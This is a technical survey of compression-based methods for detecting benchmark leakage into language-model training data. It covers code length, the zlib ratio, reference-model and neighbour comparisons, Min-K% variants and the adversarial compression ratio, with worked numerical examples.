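# Compression-based methods for detecting evaluation leakage into training data

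## Evaluation leakage and language models as compressors

A benchmark is a set of test questions, usually with reference answers, that researchers use to score and compare language models. Evaluation leakage, which most papers call contamination, is the presence of benchmark items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. Leakage makes scores hard to interpret. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare the problem to two students who both get 92% on an exam, one by working through the questions and the other by using the answer key. Most leading developers keep their training data private, so outsiders cannot check it directly. Compression-based methods instead measure how many bits the model, or an ordinary file compressor, needs to encode a test item, and treat a suspiciously short encoding as a sign that the item was in the training data.

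### How test items get into training data

Test items mostly enter training data through web crawls. Developers pretrain their models (the first and longest stage of training, on bulk text) on crawls of billions of pages, and benchmarks are posted on public pages. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search index over 46 terabytes of such text and looked up test items from 24 benchmarks. They cut each item into overlapping 50-character strings and labelled it "dirty" if at least 80% of the strings occurred in the corpus. Of the questions they sampled from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic and professional subjects, 27.7% were dirty in DCLM-baseline, a public training corpus with text up to 2022.

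The matching documents showed that benchmark items had leaked by several routes. Some questions originally came from the web, where the originals remained. Other benchmarks and online quizzes had copied items, and blogs and papers had quoted them as examples. Of the dirty items in DCLM-baseline, 82.6% appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, while 10.9% appeared with no answer. New benchmarks also become dirty quickly. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, went from 0.2% dirty in that corpus to 5.5% in a crawl from January 2025. The highest figure, 40.1% for the reading-comprehension test SQuAD, counts the passages and not the questions about them. The search also finds only exact strings, so it misses reworded copies.

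Benchmark items also enter training data later, through the smaller datasets that developers use for fine-tuning. Users paste benchmark questions into chatbots, and as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, those conversations can become candidate training data for the next model. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an openly documented model, warns about public chat logs for this reason. It also lists a coding dataset, Evol CodeAlpaca, that overlapped with 70.7% of HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Filtering does not reliably catch such cases. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, word for word in the reinforcement-learning data of Olmo 3. The Olmo team, which reports ZebraLogic scores, had run a decontamination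 step and has since fixed the error.

*Excess Separability* (2026) distinguishes several forms of leakage: a verbatim copy of the item, a paraphrase, the source document without the question, and a later discussion of the benchmark. It notes that each inflates scores by a different mechanism and to a different degree. Verbatim leakage and paraphrased leakage (the item reworded, with its meaning and answer kept) matter most for compression, because code length depends on exact wording.

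### Leakage, memorization and inflated scores

An item's presence in the training data does not imply that the model memorized it, and memorization does not imply that the benchmark score is inflated. A model has memorized an item if training on it made the model much better at predicting that exact text than it would otherwise have been. Score inflation is the part of a benchmark score that exists only because of the leak. *Excess Separability* cites earlier experiments by Magar and Schwartz in which models memorized leaked items but did not use them when answering.

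In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models, of 34 to 344 million parameters, on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems. A single copy made the test text so much more predictable that almost all the models had a lower loss on it than the fitted curves give for unlimited computing power on clean data. Yet the share of problems solved stayed near the baseline up to about 10 copies, then jumped to the ceiling at around 100. A detector could therefore correctly identify a leak of one copy even though the leak had barely affected the score.

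These models are tiny by current standards, and the threshold probably changes with model size. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, studied models of up to 65 billion parameters and found that larger ones generally gained more from leaked items, and that even one occurrence in the corpus mattered. They estimated the performance gain by subtracting the score on the items that look clean from the score on the whole benchmark. This difference is correlational, since the clean items may be harder. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing each item with a paraphrase of itself, on the assumption that a model with the skill should do equally well on both.

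Compression provides evidence most directly about memorization, from which an auditor can infer that the item was in the training data. Score inflation needs separate evidence, because an auditor can't tell from a code length whether the model got the answer right for the wrong reason.

### From prediction to bits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next one. Training adjusts the model so that the tokens that really came next become more probable, and the quantity that training drives down is the log-loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A token with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 costs 3, and one with probability 1/1000 costs about 10. Adding these up over a text x of n tokens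 gives its code length:

L(x) = −log₂ p(x₁) − log₂ p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log₂ p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

This equals −log₂ p(x), minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole text. The name is literal because arithmetic coding uses the model's probabilities to encode the text in a file of almost exactly that length. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, illustrate this with the four letters AIXI. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first letters in proportion to their probabilities. The model gives A a probability of 0.45, so choosing A leaves the interval from 0 to 0.45. After A, the letter I has probability 0.6, and choosing it leaves the interval from 0.09 to 0.36. Every letter shrinks the interval by a factor equal to its probability, so the final width is the probability of the whole string. The encoder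 then writes a binary fraction that identifies the final interval. Narrower intervals need more bits, about 3 for a width of 1/8 and about 10 for 1/1024. AIXI takes seven bits. A decoder with the same model repeats the divisions to recover the letters. With exact arithmetic, the overhead is less than two bits, however long the text is.

A better predictor is therefore a better compressor, because the more probability a model puts on the token that actually comes next, the wider the interval stays and the shorter the code gets. Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas (2026), in *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning*, give the general formula. If text comes from a source p and the encoder uses a model q, the average code length is H(p) + KL(p ‖ q). The first term is the entropy of the source, which is a lower bound for any code. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra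 length caused by the mismatch between model and source, and training on log-loss reduces it.

Delétang and colleagues used Llama 2, with seven billion parameters, to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia in pieces of 2,048 bytes to 8.9% of its original size. The ordinary compressor gzip reached 48.1% on the same pieces. Counting the model's weights as part of the compressed file raises the 8.9% to 1,408.9%, which makes the model impractical for storing one gigabyte. An auditor looking for leakage can ignore the size of the weights, since the auditor stores nothing and uses the same weights for every item. The 8.9% figure may partly reflect memorization, however, because Wikipedia is a standard ingredient of training sets.

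Code length grows with the length of the text, so researchers mostly use perplexity for comparisons. Perplexity is two to the power of the average code length per token, 2^(L(x)/n). A perplexity of 8 corresponds to a choice among eight equally likely tokens at every step. Many papers use natural logarithms and give the loss in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, and the perplexity is the same either way.

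### Eighty missing bits

A 40-token test question takes 120 bits to encode at perplexity 8 (3 bits per token) and 40 bits at perplexity 2 (1 bit per token). The 80-bit difference means that the question's probability is 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, times as high at perplexity 2, a gap large enough to need an explanation.

A language model may compress a test question well because it trained on the question and can now predict its wording. But the text could also be easy for any competent model to compress, for example because it repeats the same phrase in all four answer options or opens with a stock formula ("Which of the following best describes"). The model could also just be good at the subject. A model that has learned a lot of chemistry will predict the next word of a chemistry question better, whether or not that question was in its training data.

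The source of the 120-bit figure determines which of these explanations remain possible. If it is the same model's code length for other questions of the same length, the model's ability is held constant, at least if the subject is the same, and the short code could reflect either exposure or an easy text. If it is a different model's code length for this question, the text is held constant, but the first model may be stronger. Neither comparison rules out both alternatives to exposure. There are also in-between cases, such as when the training data included a reading passage from Wikipedia without the benchmark's question. A short code is then evidence of exposure to the passage, but not to the benchmark item.

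The total also doesn't show which tokens account for the saving. Encoding a rare surname in 1 bit instead of 20 saves as much as encoding nineteen ordinary tokens in one bit less each. The first pattern looks much more like memorization than the second.

### zlib as a yardstick

One way to allow for easy texts is to compress the item with a program that has never trained on anything. The usual choice is zlib, a free library that uses Deflate, the same method as gzip. *DEFLATE Compressed Data Format Specification version 1.3* (Deutsch, 1996) describes two stages. In the first, the program replaces each string that has already occurred within the last 32 kilobytes with a pointer that gives a distance back and a length. *An Explanation of the Deflate Algorithm* (Feldspar, 1997) gives the example "Blah blah blah blah blah!", in which one pointer meaning "go back 5, copy 18" replaces everything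 between the first six characters and the exclamation mark. (The copy can include characters it has just produced.) In the second stage, called Huffman coding, the program gives shorter bit patterns to the symbols and pointers that occur more often. English text usually shrinks by a factor of 2.5 to 3.

A text's zlib-compressed size depends only on the text and on fixed rules, so leakage cannot shorten it. If both the model and zlib compress an item well, repetition within the text may be the whole explanation, but exposure becomes more likely if only the model does. The zlib ratio applies this idea by dividing the model's loss or perplexity by the zlib size. But zlib uses only repeated strings and uneven symbol frequencies, not grammar or facts, so it compresses a famous sentence no better than an obscure one with similar spelling. It also finds few patterns to use in a short text. Delétang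 and colleagues found that gzip compressed Wikipedia to 32.3% of its original size when it processed the whole file, but only to 48.1% when it processed 2,048-byte pieces, and a 40-token question is perhaps a tenth of such a piece.

### What the auditor needs to have

*A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding et al., 2024) sorts detection methods by whether the training data are open and by how much access the auditor has to the model. An auditor who has the training corpus can compare its documents directly with test items, without querying the model. String search and normalized compression distance, which measures how much better two texts compress together than separately, both work this way.

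When an auditor doesn't have the training corpus, the methods available depend on their access to the model. White-box access includes the weights, while gray-box access provides token probabilities but not the weights. Either is enough to compute code length, perplexity and every score built on them, as long as the auditor can get probabilities for the tokens of the test item itself. An interface that provides probabilities only for text the model has just generated is not enough.

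With black-box access, an auditor sees only generated text and cannot compute a code length. Ravaut and colleagues place most closed commercial models in this category. The auditor can still try to get the model to reproduce the test item. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes such an audit of a coding benchmark built from public software repositories. An automated prober questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and for some tasks each model reproduced the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem statement. Reproduction is strong evidence of leakage, though a model may have trained on an item and still fail to reproduce it.

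### How to score a detector

Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. A detector scores each text, for instance by its perplexity, and flags those on the suspicious side of a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of training texts it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of other texts it flags. Moving the threshold to flag more training texts usually flags more of the others too.

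The most common summary is the AUC, the area under the curve that plots these two rates against each other. It equals the probability that the method ranks a random seen item as more likely to have been seen than a random unseen one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The other summary is the true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate. *ReCaLL* (2024), which introduced a membership score for language models, uses a false-positive rate of 1%.

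AUC and the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate can disagree badly. Suppose an auditor ranks 100 seen and 100 unseen items by perplexity, lowest first. Two seen items come first, followed by 30 unseen items that happen to be easy text, then the other 98 seen items, and finally the remaining 70 unseen ones. The top two seen items rank above all 100 unseen items and the other 98 rank above 70 each, so the seen item ranks higher in 7,060 of the 10,000 possible pairs. This gives an AUC of 0.71, which looks respectable. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the auditor may flag only one unseen item and so catches only the top two seen items, a true-positive rate of 2%. To catch a third, the auditor would have to flag all 30 easy unseen items as well.

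A membership detector can beat chance overall yet find few or no training examples at low false-positive rates. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) trained an image classifier on half of a standard dataset, then guessed that images with low loss had been in the training data. The guesses were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the guesses should have been most reliable, they were right only 48% of the time. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the method found no training images. Nearly all of its advantage over chance came from recognizing images that had not been in the training data. *ImpMIA* (2025) reports two other methods for image classifiers that both had an AUC of about 0.81. At very low false-positive rates, one found far more training images than the other, but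 still only 2.76% of them.

The false-positive rate matters especially in benchmark audits because leaked questions may be a small minority. If 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions have leaked, a detector that catches 60% of leaked questions at a 10% false-positive rate will flag 30 leaked questions and 95 clean ones.

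## Scores for a single test item

An auditor who can get token probabilities from a model can use them to score each test item. The simplest score, the item's perplexity, cannot distinguish leaked text from text that is easy to predict. Most other scores therefore compare the item's code length with an estimate of what it would be if the model had never seen the item, and they differ in how they obtain that estimate.

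Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, prove that under idealized conditions the best possible score is a likelihood ratio:

Λ(x) = P_M(x) / P_Q(x)

Here M is the audited model and Q is the true distribution of human-written text. The quantity log₂ Λ(x) = L_Q(x) − L_M(x) is the number of bits the model saves compared with an ideal encoder based on Q that has no access to the training set.

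The proof assumes a model large enough and trained thoroughly enough to give each text exactly the probability with which it occurs in the training set. Suppose x occurs k times among N training texts. If every copy is there by chance, k is the number of successes in N draws, each with success probability q = P_Q(x). If someone added one copy and any others are there by chance, k is 1 plus the number of successes in N − 1 draws. The ratio of the second probability of k to the first is k/(Nq), the actual count divided by the expected count. A text with an expected count of 0.001 that occurs once has a ratio of 1,000.

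Real models do not reproduce frequencies like this, and they usually pass over their data only once, as Koike and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody can compute P_Q either. The ratio still helps explain the practical scores, because many of them replace P_Q with a proxy.

### Raw perplexity

Raw perplexity, 2^(L(x)/n), doesn't use P_Q. The auditor flags items whose perplexity is below a threshold, which takes only one pass through the model. This can wrongly flag text that is predictable even to a model that hasn't seen it. *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison* (Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2023) argues that the simplicity of a sentence usually affects its loss much more than the model's exposure to it does.

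In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) tried to recover training text from GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. They had the model generate 200,000 texts of 256 tokens each and examined the ones with the lowest perplexity. Some were real training text, such as the MIT software licence, which occurs thousands of times. But many were false alarms, and most of those repeated a phrase ("I love you. I love you..."). GPT-2 gives such text a high probability even though people rarely write it.

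The researchers then compared six scores on three sets of 200,000 texts. GPT-2 generated the first set without a prompt, the second without a prompt but with more randomness in the opening tokens, and the third from snippets of 5 to 10 tokens of web text. For each score and set, the researchers took 100 of the 1,000 texts ranked most suspicious by that score, searched for them online and had GPT-2's developers check them against the training data. Of the 1,800 candidates, 604 contained memorized training text. The table gives the number of these out of 100 for each score and set.

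| Score | No prompt | More random opening | Web-text prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Lowest perplexity in any 50-token window | 33 | 28 | 58 |
| Ratio to GPT-2 Small | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Ratio to GPT-2 Medium | 38 | 33 | 45 |
| Zlib ratio | 59 | 46 | 67 |
| Lowercase ratio | 53 | 22 | 60 |

Raw perplexity did worst in every column, but this test put it at a disadvantage because GPT-2 had generated the texts and so assigned many of them high probability. This is less of a problem for an auditor with a fixed list of human-written questions. The counts also cover only the most suspicious texts, so they don't show how much memorized text each score missed.

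The window score is for texts in which the model has memorized only one passage. It could help with a long reading passage that someone copied into a new test item, but not with a 40-token question, which is shorter than the window.

### The zlib ratio

The zlib ratio uses an ordinary compressor as the stand-in for human text:

zlib ratio = L_M(x) / Z(x)

This score divides the model's loss on a text x by Z(x), the text's size in bits after zlib compression. A low ratio suggests that the text was in the training data. Repetitive text, such as "I love you" written many times, can have a low loss even if the model never trained on it. Because zlib compresses repeated strings well, Z(x) is also small for such text, and the ratio removes this kind of false alarm.

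Two invented items, A and B, illustrate the calculation. Each has 40 tokens and a total loss of 100 bits under the audited model, so both have a perplexity of about 5.7 and perplexity alone cannot separate them. Zlib compresses A to 1,200 bits and B to 480, perhaps because B repeats a phrase in all four answer options. The ratio of loss to compressed size is 100/1,200 = 0.083 for A and 100/480 = 0.208 for B, so only A appears to have been in the training data.

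The ratio can also be low for text that is easy to predict, because zlib does not use grammar. Suppose a third item, C, consists of stock exam phrases without repeated strings ("Read the passage below and choose the best answer"). The model could also encode it in 100 bits and zlib in 1,200. Its ratio would be as low as A's, although any competent model could predict it easily.

### Total or mean loss

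The papers divide different quantities by the zlib size. Carlini and colleagues first describe the numerator as the perplexity, but for their experiment they give it as the logarithm of the perplexity, which is the mean loss per token, L(x)/n. Koike and colleagues use the log-probability of the whole text, which is the total loss, as in the example above.

With the mean, longer texts get lower scores whether or not the model has seen them. Zlib's output grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text, so Z(x) is about c·n, where c is the number of zlib bits per token. The two versions then become:

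mean version: (L/n) / (c·n), which shrinks as n grows

total version: L / (c·n) = (L/n) / c, which does not depend on n

Doubling the length of a text at the same difficulty halves the mean version of the score but doesn't change the total version. With c = 30, as for item A, a seen question of 40 tokens at 2 bits per token has a mean score of 2/1,200 = 0.0017. An unseen question of 80 tokens at 3 bits per token has a lower mean score, 3/2,400 = 0.0013, so it wrongly looks more suspicious. The total scores are 80/1,200 = 0.067 for the seen question and 240/2,400 = 0.1 for the unseen one, which correctly makes the seen question look more suspicious.

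This bias could not appear in the GPT-2 experiment because every text had 256 tokens. Benchmark items vary much more in length, from one-line questions to passages of several hundred words, so an auditor should use the total loss or compare only items of similar length. The score based on total loss has a milder bias in the other direction, since zlib compresses long texts somewhat better than short ones.

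### The lowercase ratio

Carlini and colleagues also compared the model's perplexity on a text with its perplexity on the same text in lower case:

lowercase ratio = PPL(x) / PPL(lowercase x)

If a model has memorized a text with its exact capitalization, lowercasing the text should raise the model's loss more than it would for an unfamiliar text. The auditor needs only the model and a second pass through it. Comparing the original with the lowercased version holds the subject and wording constant, which a comparison with zlib does not.

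In practice the score found text with unusual capitals, such as news headlines and error logs. An ordinary test question has few capitals apart from names and the first word of each sentence, so lowercasing it changes little. Any model that has learned normal English spelling also assigns "paris" a lower probability than "Paris", even if the question was not in its training data. The score is useless for languages without capital letters, such as Chinese.

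### Comparison with a reference model

A second language model, R, is a better stand-in for human text than zlib because it knows grammar and common facts. The auditor computes either a ratio of code lengths or the number of bits saved:

reference ratio = L_M(x) / L_R(x)

bits saved = L_R(x) − L_M(x)

In the invented example, the reference model encodes item A in 190 bits and item B in 105, giving ratios of 0.53 and 0.95 and savings of 90 and 5 bits. As with zlib, only A of the two appears to have been seen in training. But the reference model also encodes item C, which is made of stock exam phrases, in only about 105 bits, so C is not flagged, as it would have been with zlib.

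Carlini and colleagues used the ratio of log-perplexities, which is the same as the first formula if both models split text into the same tokens. If they don't, the auditor should compare total bits for the text, because bits per token aren't comparable between the two models. The number of bits saved also depends on the text's length. A model that uses half a bit less per token than the reference saves 20 bits on a 40-token question and 200 on a 400-token passage, even if it saw neither in training.

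The score depends on the choice of R. R must not have been trained on the item, or both codes will be short and the score will not show the leak. It should also be about as capable as the audited model, or the audited model's greater ability will look like exposure to the item. Carlini and colleagues suggest using either a model with separate training data or a much smaller model with the same training data, on the conjecture that small models memorize fewer rare texts. Separate training is hard to verify when developers keep their data private. A much smaller model will be less capable, so the score may flag any item that is difficult for it.

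R also needs to be trained on text similar to the item being tested. Mattern and colleagues fine-tuned a small GPT-2 on news summaries. Using a reference model trained on other summaries from the same collection and the same news categories, they found 18.9% of the training texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. With references trained on other categories or on another news dataset, they found less than 5%. An auditor of a commercial model usually has only a less closely matched reference of this kind. *ReCaLL* adds that searching through many candidates for the best reference model is resource-intensive and may not be feasible.

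The scores also find different kinds of text. In the GPT-2 experiment, the zlib ratio mostly found text with many copies, such as headlines, licences and forum boilerplate. It found only one string of random-looking characters, while the comparisons with GPT-2 Small and Medium found 13 and 10. *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar split in CodeParrot, a model that generates Python. For perplexity, the zlib ratio and the ratio between two models, over 97 of the 100 highest-ranked outputs contained memorized code. However, the first two favoured licence notices, while the two-model ratio favoured working code. A leaked test question probably has few copies and little boilerplate, which is a reason to use a reference model if a suitable one exists.

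Zare Zade, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models*, avoid searching for a reference model by deriving one from the audited model. They raise every token probability to the power 1/τ and rescale the results to sum to 1. A temperature τ above 1 flattens the probabilities, and they treat this as imitating a model that has trained less. They then count tokens that are much more likely under the original model than under the flattened one as evidence of exposure. This takes little compute, but flattening lowers the probability of any confident prediction, whether or not the confidence comes from exposure. The flattened model has also seen the same data as the original, so it cannot be used to determine how an unexposed model would handle the item.

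### Comparison with slightly altered neighbours

Mattern and colleagues keep the audited model and change the text instead. They make m close variants of the item, called neighbours, and compute:

neighbour score = L_M(x) − average of L_M over the m neighbours

A strongly negative score means that the original sentence has a much shorter code than its neighbours. If the sentences are all equally natural, a model that has seen none of them should give them similar code lengths, so such a score suggests exposure to the original.

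The difficult part is making neighbours that are equally natural. The researchers use BERT, a model that fills in missing words, to replace one word at a time. Hiding the word could change the meaning, since BERT might complete "The movie was ..." with "bad" when the original says "great". They instead randomly delete 70% of the numbers that represent the word inside BERT, which keeps some information about its meaning. They rank each candidate by BERT's probability for it divided by one minus the probability of the original word. Their main setup keeps the 100 best neighbours, so each item requires 101 passes through the audited model.

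Test questions are poorly suited to this method. Replacing "mitochondria" in a biology question may make the question false or senseless, and a model that knows biology will give the altered version a lower probability. The score then measures subject knowledge. Repetitive items like B are also a problem, because changing one word in one of four identical phrases breaks the pattern, so the neighbour takes more bits to encode. The method can also miss a leak if the training data contained near-copies of the item that match some of the neighbours.

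*ReCaLL* leaves the text alone and changes what comes before it. The score is the item's log-likelihood after a prefix P of texts that the model has not seen, divided by its log-likelihood without the prefix. In code lengths:

ReCaLL score = L_M(x | P) / L_M(x)

A high score suggests that the model has seen the text, because an unfamiliar prefix should disturb its memory of a seen text more than its general ability to predict an unseen one. The auditor needs a prefix made of texts that are certainly unseen, such as ones written after the model's release. If those texts share a date or topic with the other unseen items, the prefix makes these items easier to predict and lowers their scores for a reason unrelated to memory.

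### The least likely tokens

All the scores so far use the total or average cost of a text. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, look only at its most expensive tokens. They reason that an unseen text usually contains a few words that the model finds very surprising, such as an unexpected name or number, while a seen text contains fewer. Their score, Min-K%, takes the k per cent of tokens with the lowest probability and averages their log-probabilities:

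Min-K%(x) = (1/E) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the E least likely tokens

Min-K% Prob averages the log-probabilities of the k% of tokens in a test item to which the model assigns the lowest probability. It needs the same inputs as perplexity. A score close to zero suggests that the item may have been in the training data. Shi and colleagues tried values of k from 10 to 50 on one LLaMA model, found that 20 worked best, and used it throughout.

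Two invented 40-token items show how Min-K% differs from perplexity. Each has a total log loss of 100 bits. In the first, every token contributes 2.5 bits. In the second, 8 tokens contribute 10 bits each and the other 32 contribute 0.625 bits each. With k = 20, Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of the 8 least likely tokens, which gives base-2 scores of −2.5 and −10. The items have the same perplexity, but the first has a much higher Min-K% score, which is stronger evidence of leakage, because none of its tokens were very unlikely under the model.

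An item may contain no surprising tokens simply because it uses common words and familiar phrases. Min-K% doesn't estimate how hard the text should have been to predict, so Koike and colleagues leave it out of their family of likelihood ratios. Scores for short items are also noisier, because a single misprint or unusual number can change an average of only 8 tokens a lot.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, correct for the difficulty of each position. In the notation of *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026), the score for one token is:

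(log p(x_t | x_<t) − μ) / σ

Here x_<t is the text before the token, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probabilities of all possible next tokens, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. The final score is the average of the lowest k per cent of token values. A token scores well if its log-probability is above μ, even if its probability is low.

For example, suppose the actual next token has a probability of 1/8. If a single other token has the remaining 7/8, the score is −2.65. If 56 other tokens share the remaining 7/8 equally, the actual token is the most likely one and the score is +2.65. Min-K% treats the two cases alike. The correction is based on the idea that training tends to push the likelihood towards a local peak at each training text, so a seen text should be more likely than the alternatives around it. But a token can also be the most likely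 one because it is the obvious word. Min-K%++ also needs the probabilities of the whole vocabulary at every position, so it can't be used with an interface that reports only the probability of the actual token. *Gap-K%* (2026) uses a simpler comparison, the gap between the actual token and the model's top prediction.

The entropy of the model's prediction, −μ, measures how uncertain the model is before it sees the next token. In *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026) multiply this entropy by an adjustable weight λ and subtract it from the token's loss. They average the result over the first occurrence of each distinct token, and a low average suggests that the model saw the text in training. A low loss is therefore stronger evidence when the model was uncertain. They prove that this score separates seen from unseen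 texts more clearly than loss alone if both groups have the same average entropy, loss and entropy tend to rise and fall together, and λ is not too large.

The equal-entropy condition is questionable for memorized text. A model that has memorized a sentence is certain about each next word, so exposure lowers the entropy along with the loss. In Ke and colleagues' plots, the loss and entropy of seen texts shift together as exposure increases. Subtracting the entropy therefore removes some of the evidence as well as some of the noise. Ke and colleagues also derive conditions for unequal averages, but an auditor can check these only with texts already known to be in or out of the training data.

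### Calibration by token frequency

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models*, start from a weakness of Min-K% on common words. In their example, an unseen text with common words like "boys" and "great" scores −0.88, and a seen text with rare words like "erudite" and "conundrum" scores −2.94. Min-K% therefore ranks the unseen text as more likely to have been seen, because the model still assigns low probability to the rare words in the other text even though it has trained on them.

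Their method, DC-PDD, gives more credit for predicting rare words. For each token it multiplies the model's probability by the token's cost under a simple frequency table:

αᵢ = −p_M(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) · log f(xᵢ)

f(xᵢ) = (count of xᵢ in the corpus + 1) / (N + V)

N is the number of tokens in a public reference corpus and V is the size of the model's vocabulary. Adding 1 to each count prevents a frequency of zero. The English reference corpus is about 15 gigabytes of C4, a public collection of web text. The method caps each α so that a few tokens cannot dominate, and averages over only the first occurrence of each token, because a word becomes easier to predict once it has appeared in the text. A high average suggests that the test item was in the training data.

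Suppose the model gives two words a probability of 1/2 each. One word makes up 1/32 of the corpus and the other makes up about one millionth. With base-2 logarithms, the first has α = 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and the second has α = 0.5 × 20 = 10. Before any limit is applied, the rare word counts four times as much as the common one.

The frequency table's main weakness is that it ignores context. "Photosynthesis" is a rare word, but any model trained on some biology will give it a high probability after "Plants turn sunlight into sugar through". DC-PDD treats that high probability as evidence of exposure. Science and medical benchmarks contain many such terms, so the method could wrongly flag a model that was trained on the subject but not on the test questions.

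The limit on α also changes what the score measures. Zhang and colleagues set it to 0.01 for Wikipedia texts and Chinese patents. With natural logarithms, a word that makes up 3% of the corpus reaches this limit when the model gives it a probability of only 0.3%, and a one-in-a-million word reaches it at 0.07%. Almost every token therefore has the same α unless the model gives it a very low probability, and the score mostly depends on the share of these low-probability tokens, much as Min-K% does. For books they set the limit to 10, which few tokens can reach, so the weighting by rarity has its full effect. An auditor of a new benchmark has to choose between these two behaviours, usually without labelled examples to guide the choice.

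### The adversarial compression ratio

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, propose a different kind of compression. They look for the shortest prompt that makes the model output a text exactly. For a text y, the adversarial compression ratio (ACR) is:

ACR(M, y) = |y| / |x*|

x* is the shortest such prompt, and the bars stand for length in tokens. The model always outputs its most probable next token, so a given prompt always produces the same text. Schwarzschild and colleagues count y as memorized if the ratio is above 1, meaning that the prompt is shorter than the text. A 6-token prompt that produces a 24-token sentence gives a ratio of 4. The argument is that the missing information must be stored in the model's weights.

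Nobody can try every possible prompt, so the researchers use a search called MiniPrompt. It starts with five random tokens and improves them with GCG, an optimization method from research on making models break their safety rules. GCG uses the model's gradients to shortlist replacements for each token, then tries random single replacements from the shortlist and keeps the one that makes the target text most probable. If the prompt produces the exact text, MiniPrompt starts again with one token fewer. If it doesn't do so within a set number of steps, 200 at first, MiniPrompt adds five tokens and starts again. The search ends when it reaches a length that earlier results have already settled. It may miss a shorter prompt, so the true ratio can be higher than the one it finds.

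The search needs access to the model's weights and a lot of computing time. For models under 7 billion parameters, searching one text took from a few minutes to about ten hours on a single GPU. This is manageable for a handful of suspicious items but not for a benchmark with thousands.

Schwarzschild and colleagues prefer this measure to perplexity, which they call "sensitive and hackable". Small changes to the weights can shift perplexity a lot, and a developer can change it without changing the most probable output. For example, if the right token has a probability of 0.9 and one alternative has 0.1, a temperature of 2 changes these to 0.75 and 0.25. The right token's code length rises from 0.15 to 0.42 bits, but it is still the most probable token.

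This criticism matters most when a developer wants to hide memorization, for example in a copyright case. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a small model on 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, then trained it to forget 5% of them. After 16 steps, it no longer completed any of the forgotten answers exactly, but short optimized prompts still elicited a considerable share of them. Rescaling is less of a problem for a benchmark auditor who compares items within one unmodified model, since it affects all the items.

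ACR produced few false alarms in tests on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with public training data. For random strings of tokens and news sentences published after training, the researchers never found a prompt shorter than the target that made the model output it. They found one for 47% of a set of famous quotes. Rewording the quotes reduced this to 11%, so the measure depends heavily on exact wording.

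Predictable text can still have a high ratio without having been memorized. For example, a chat model will respond to a short instruction to count from 1 to 1,000 with a very long output. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge this exception but leave it aside because their main concern is creative writing. They also suggest replacing the threshold of 1 with the compression ratio that an ordinary compressor achieves on the same text. Far fewer texts counted as memorized when a compressor for short strings set the threshold.

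Counting tokens instead of bits also weakens the argument about stored information. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each prompt token can carry up to 15.6 bits, so a 10-token prompt can carry 156 bits. The audited model needs only 100 bits to encode item A, so in principle a 10-token prompt could specify all 40 tokens of A without memorization. The results for random strings and recent news suggest that the search cannot use this capacity efficiently. The absence of false alarms is therefore an experimental finding about particular models and search methods, and does not follow from the definition.

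ACR's greater limitation for leakage audits is that it misses weaker exposure. Only some of the Wikipedia sentences in Pythia's training data could be reproduced from a prompt shorter than the sentence, and those were mostly stock sentences that occur many times online. To reproduce a text exactly, the model must rank every token first. Training on a single copy can make many tokens more probable without moving all of them to first place, and the prompt must then move the others there. Item A still takes 2.5 bits per token to encode, so the model's first choice probably differs from the actual text at many positions. A search might well find no prompt shorter than 40 tokens, and A would then count as not memorized, even though the audited model encodes it in 90 fewer bits than the reference model.

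## Compression distances between a test item and a training document

An auditor who has the training corpus can compare each test item with the training documents using an ordinary compressor such as gzip. If a document contains the item, appending the item to it should barely increase the compressed size, because gzip replaces repeated text with short pointers.

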